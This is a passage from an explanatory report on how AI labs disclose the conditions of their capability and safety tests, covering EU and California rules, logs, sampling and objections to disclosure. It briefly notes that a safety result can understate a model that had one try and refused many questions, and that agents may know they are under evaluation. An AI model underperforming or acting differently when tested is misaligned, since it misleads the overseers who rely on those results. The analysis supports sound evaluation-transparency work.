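| Unknowns | How the agent would handle a rejection, how often it would succeed, and what the team missed in the logs | Blank on whether outsiders could build the browser |

Cursor could have filled in most of these blanks in an afternoon, since Lin supplied several of the answers soon afterwards. But filling in the form doesn't make weak evidence strong. "One full run" is an honest entry, though an agent that succeeds only one time in five would still succeed on a single run a fifth of the time.

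Whoever runs the demonstration should fill in the first five lines before it starts and give them to someone outside the team. This would meet Tao's demand for a method stated in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting on AI tests, includes a comparison of planned and actual resources, with an explanation of any difference. The extra 24 hours in the shadow evaluations is a good example of such a difference.

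In the line for attempts, the team should also state what it repeated. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a robotics benchmark in which the robot attempts each task three times, always from one fixed scene. Three successes show that the robot is consistent in that scene, but they don't show whether it could still do the task if someone moved the table.

### What the law requires

No rule in the European Union or California requires a company to fill in a disclosure form for a public demonstration. Their rules concern safety work on the most advanced models.

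The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties in July 2025. Companies that do not sign it must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement, including demands for information and recalls of models, could begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

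The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant test and how they elicited the model. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per test. Elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could manage, and testing teams must have adequate time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. The clause on reporting tests does not mention the number of attempts or human interventions, though a description of "how the evaluations were conducted" ought to cover both.

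The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public receives a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed, only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), requires developers of frontier models to publish a report for each new model. The report must include the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, among other things, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. An ordinary system card can satisfy these duties, as ZwillGen, another law firm, notes.

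Nothing on that list concerns elicitation, budgets or the number of attempts. A company could apparently report that its model failed a weapons test without adding that the model had one try and refused half the questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the related criticism that the law lacks a robust requirement for outside verification and risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases. The group advocates stricter rules, but Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also judged the regime "foundational but limited".

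European regulators therefore learn the conditions of a test, but the public mostly does not. Californians get a public document, but it need not include those conditions. Neither set of rules covers an olympiad score, a robot video or a new theorem unless the company relies on it in a risk assessment. Securities law covers some such claims, as the Presto and Nate cases showed, but only because investors heard them.

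### Objections to disclosure

Companies can fairly say that a full account of their prompts and scaffolds would help competitors, but a rival learns almost nothing from the number of interventions or the name of the grader. Cost is more sensitive because it reveals how efficient a system is, though a range is usually enough. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and printing a statement from that body. They were concerned with details that might help someone misuse a model. The method suits trade secrets equally well, but in either case the statement is worth little if the company can veto it.

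Releasing logs costs less than it sounds. A log of 300 million tokens is only about 1.2 gigabytes of text, so the main expense is removing passwords, private messages and other people's data. A team that can't afford to clean the whole log can clean a random sample. The sample has to be random because a company that picks its own will pick flattering ones. If people helped in one run out of a hundred, five randomly chosen runs would include none of those runs about 95% of the time, so a small sample can't replace a complete list of interventions.

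The worry that future models will learn from published tests is well founded, since Owen and Bye saw this happen to their own test before they had finished writing it up. But only the questions and solutions need protection, and a form can give the budget, the scaffold and the number of tries without revealing any answers. Reed and colleagues argue that a single example question can show outsiders what a private test measures while keeping many of the benefits of secrecy. Developers can also hold back the full logs until they retire the test. Kapoor and colleagues chose openness instead. They told their agent that it was under evaluation, partly because they expect future agents to come across descriptions of their trials.

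The best-supported objection to disclosure is that headlines drop the caveats. OpenAI did mention the 17 heroes in its announcement, and Meta did label its experimental Llama model in small print. Writers can prevent this by putting the main condition in the claim, so that anyone who repeats the claim repeats the condition, as in "OpenAI Five beats the world champions at a 17-hero version of Dota 2". TechCentral's story left out the restrictions, but it would probably have included this one if the claim had been worded that way.

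Choosing the main condition takes judgement, but a workable rule is to pick the one whose omission would mislead readers most. For AlphaProof's silver-medal score in 2024, that was the three days of computing. For a reassuring safety test, it might be a limit on the system, such as the single attempt in "the model failed to break into the server in one attempt".

An editor can still cut the condition, and a company that includes it will look weaker than a rival that does not. Few companies will accept that disadvantage alone, so the pressure to disclose has to come from whoever runs the contest or publishes the results. A contest could refuse to confirm an AI's score without a completed form, and a leaderboard could print the number of private trials beside each entry. Whether readers would then judge the claims better is an open question, but it could be tested easily. Researchers could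 show two groups the same result, one with the condition in the headline and one with it in the tenth paragraph, and ask each group what the system can do.
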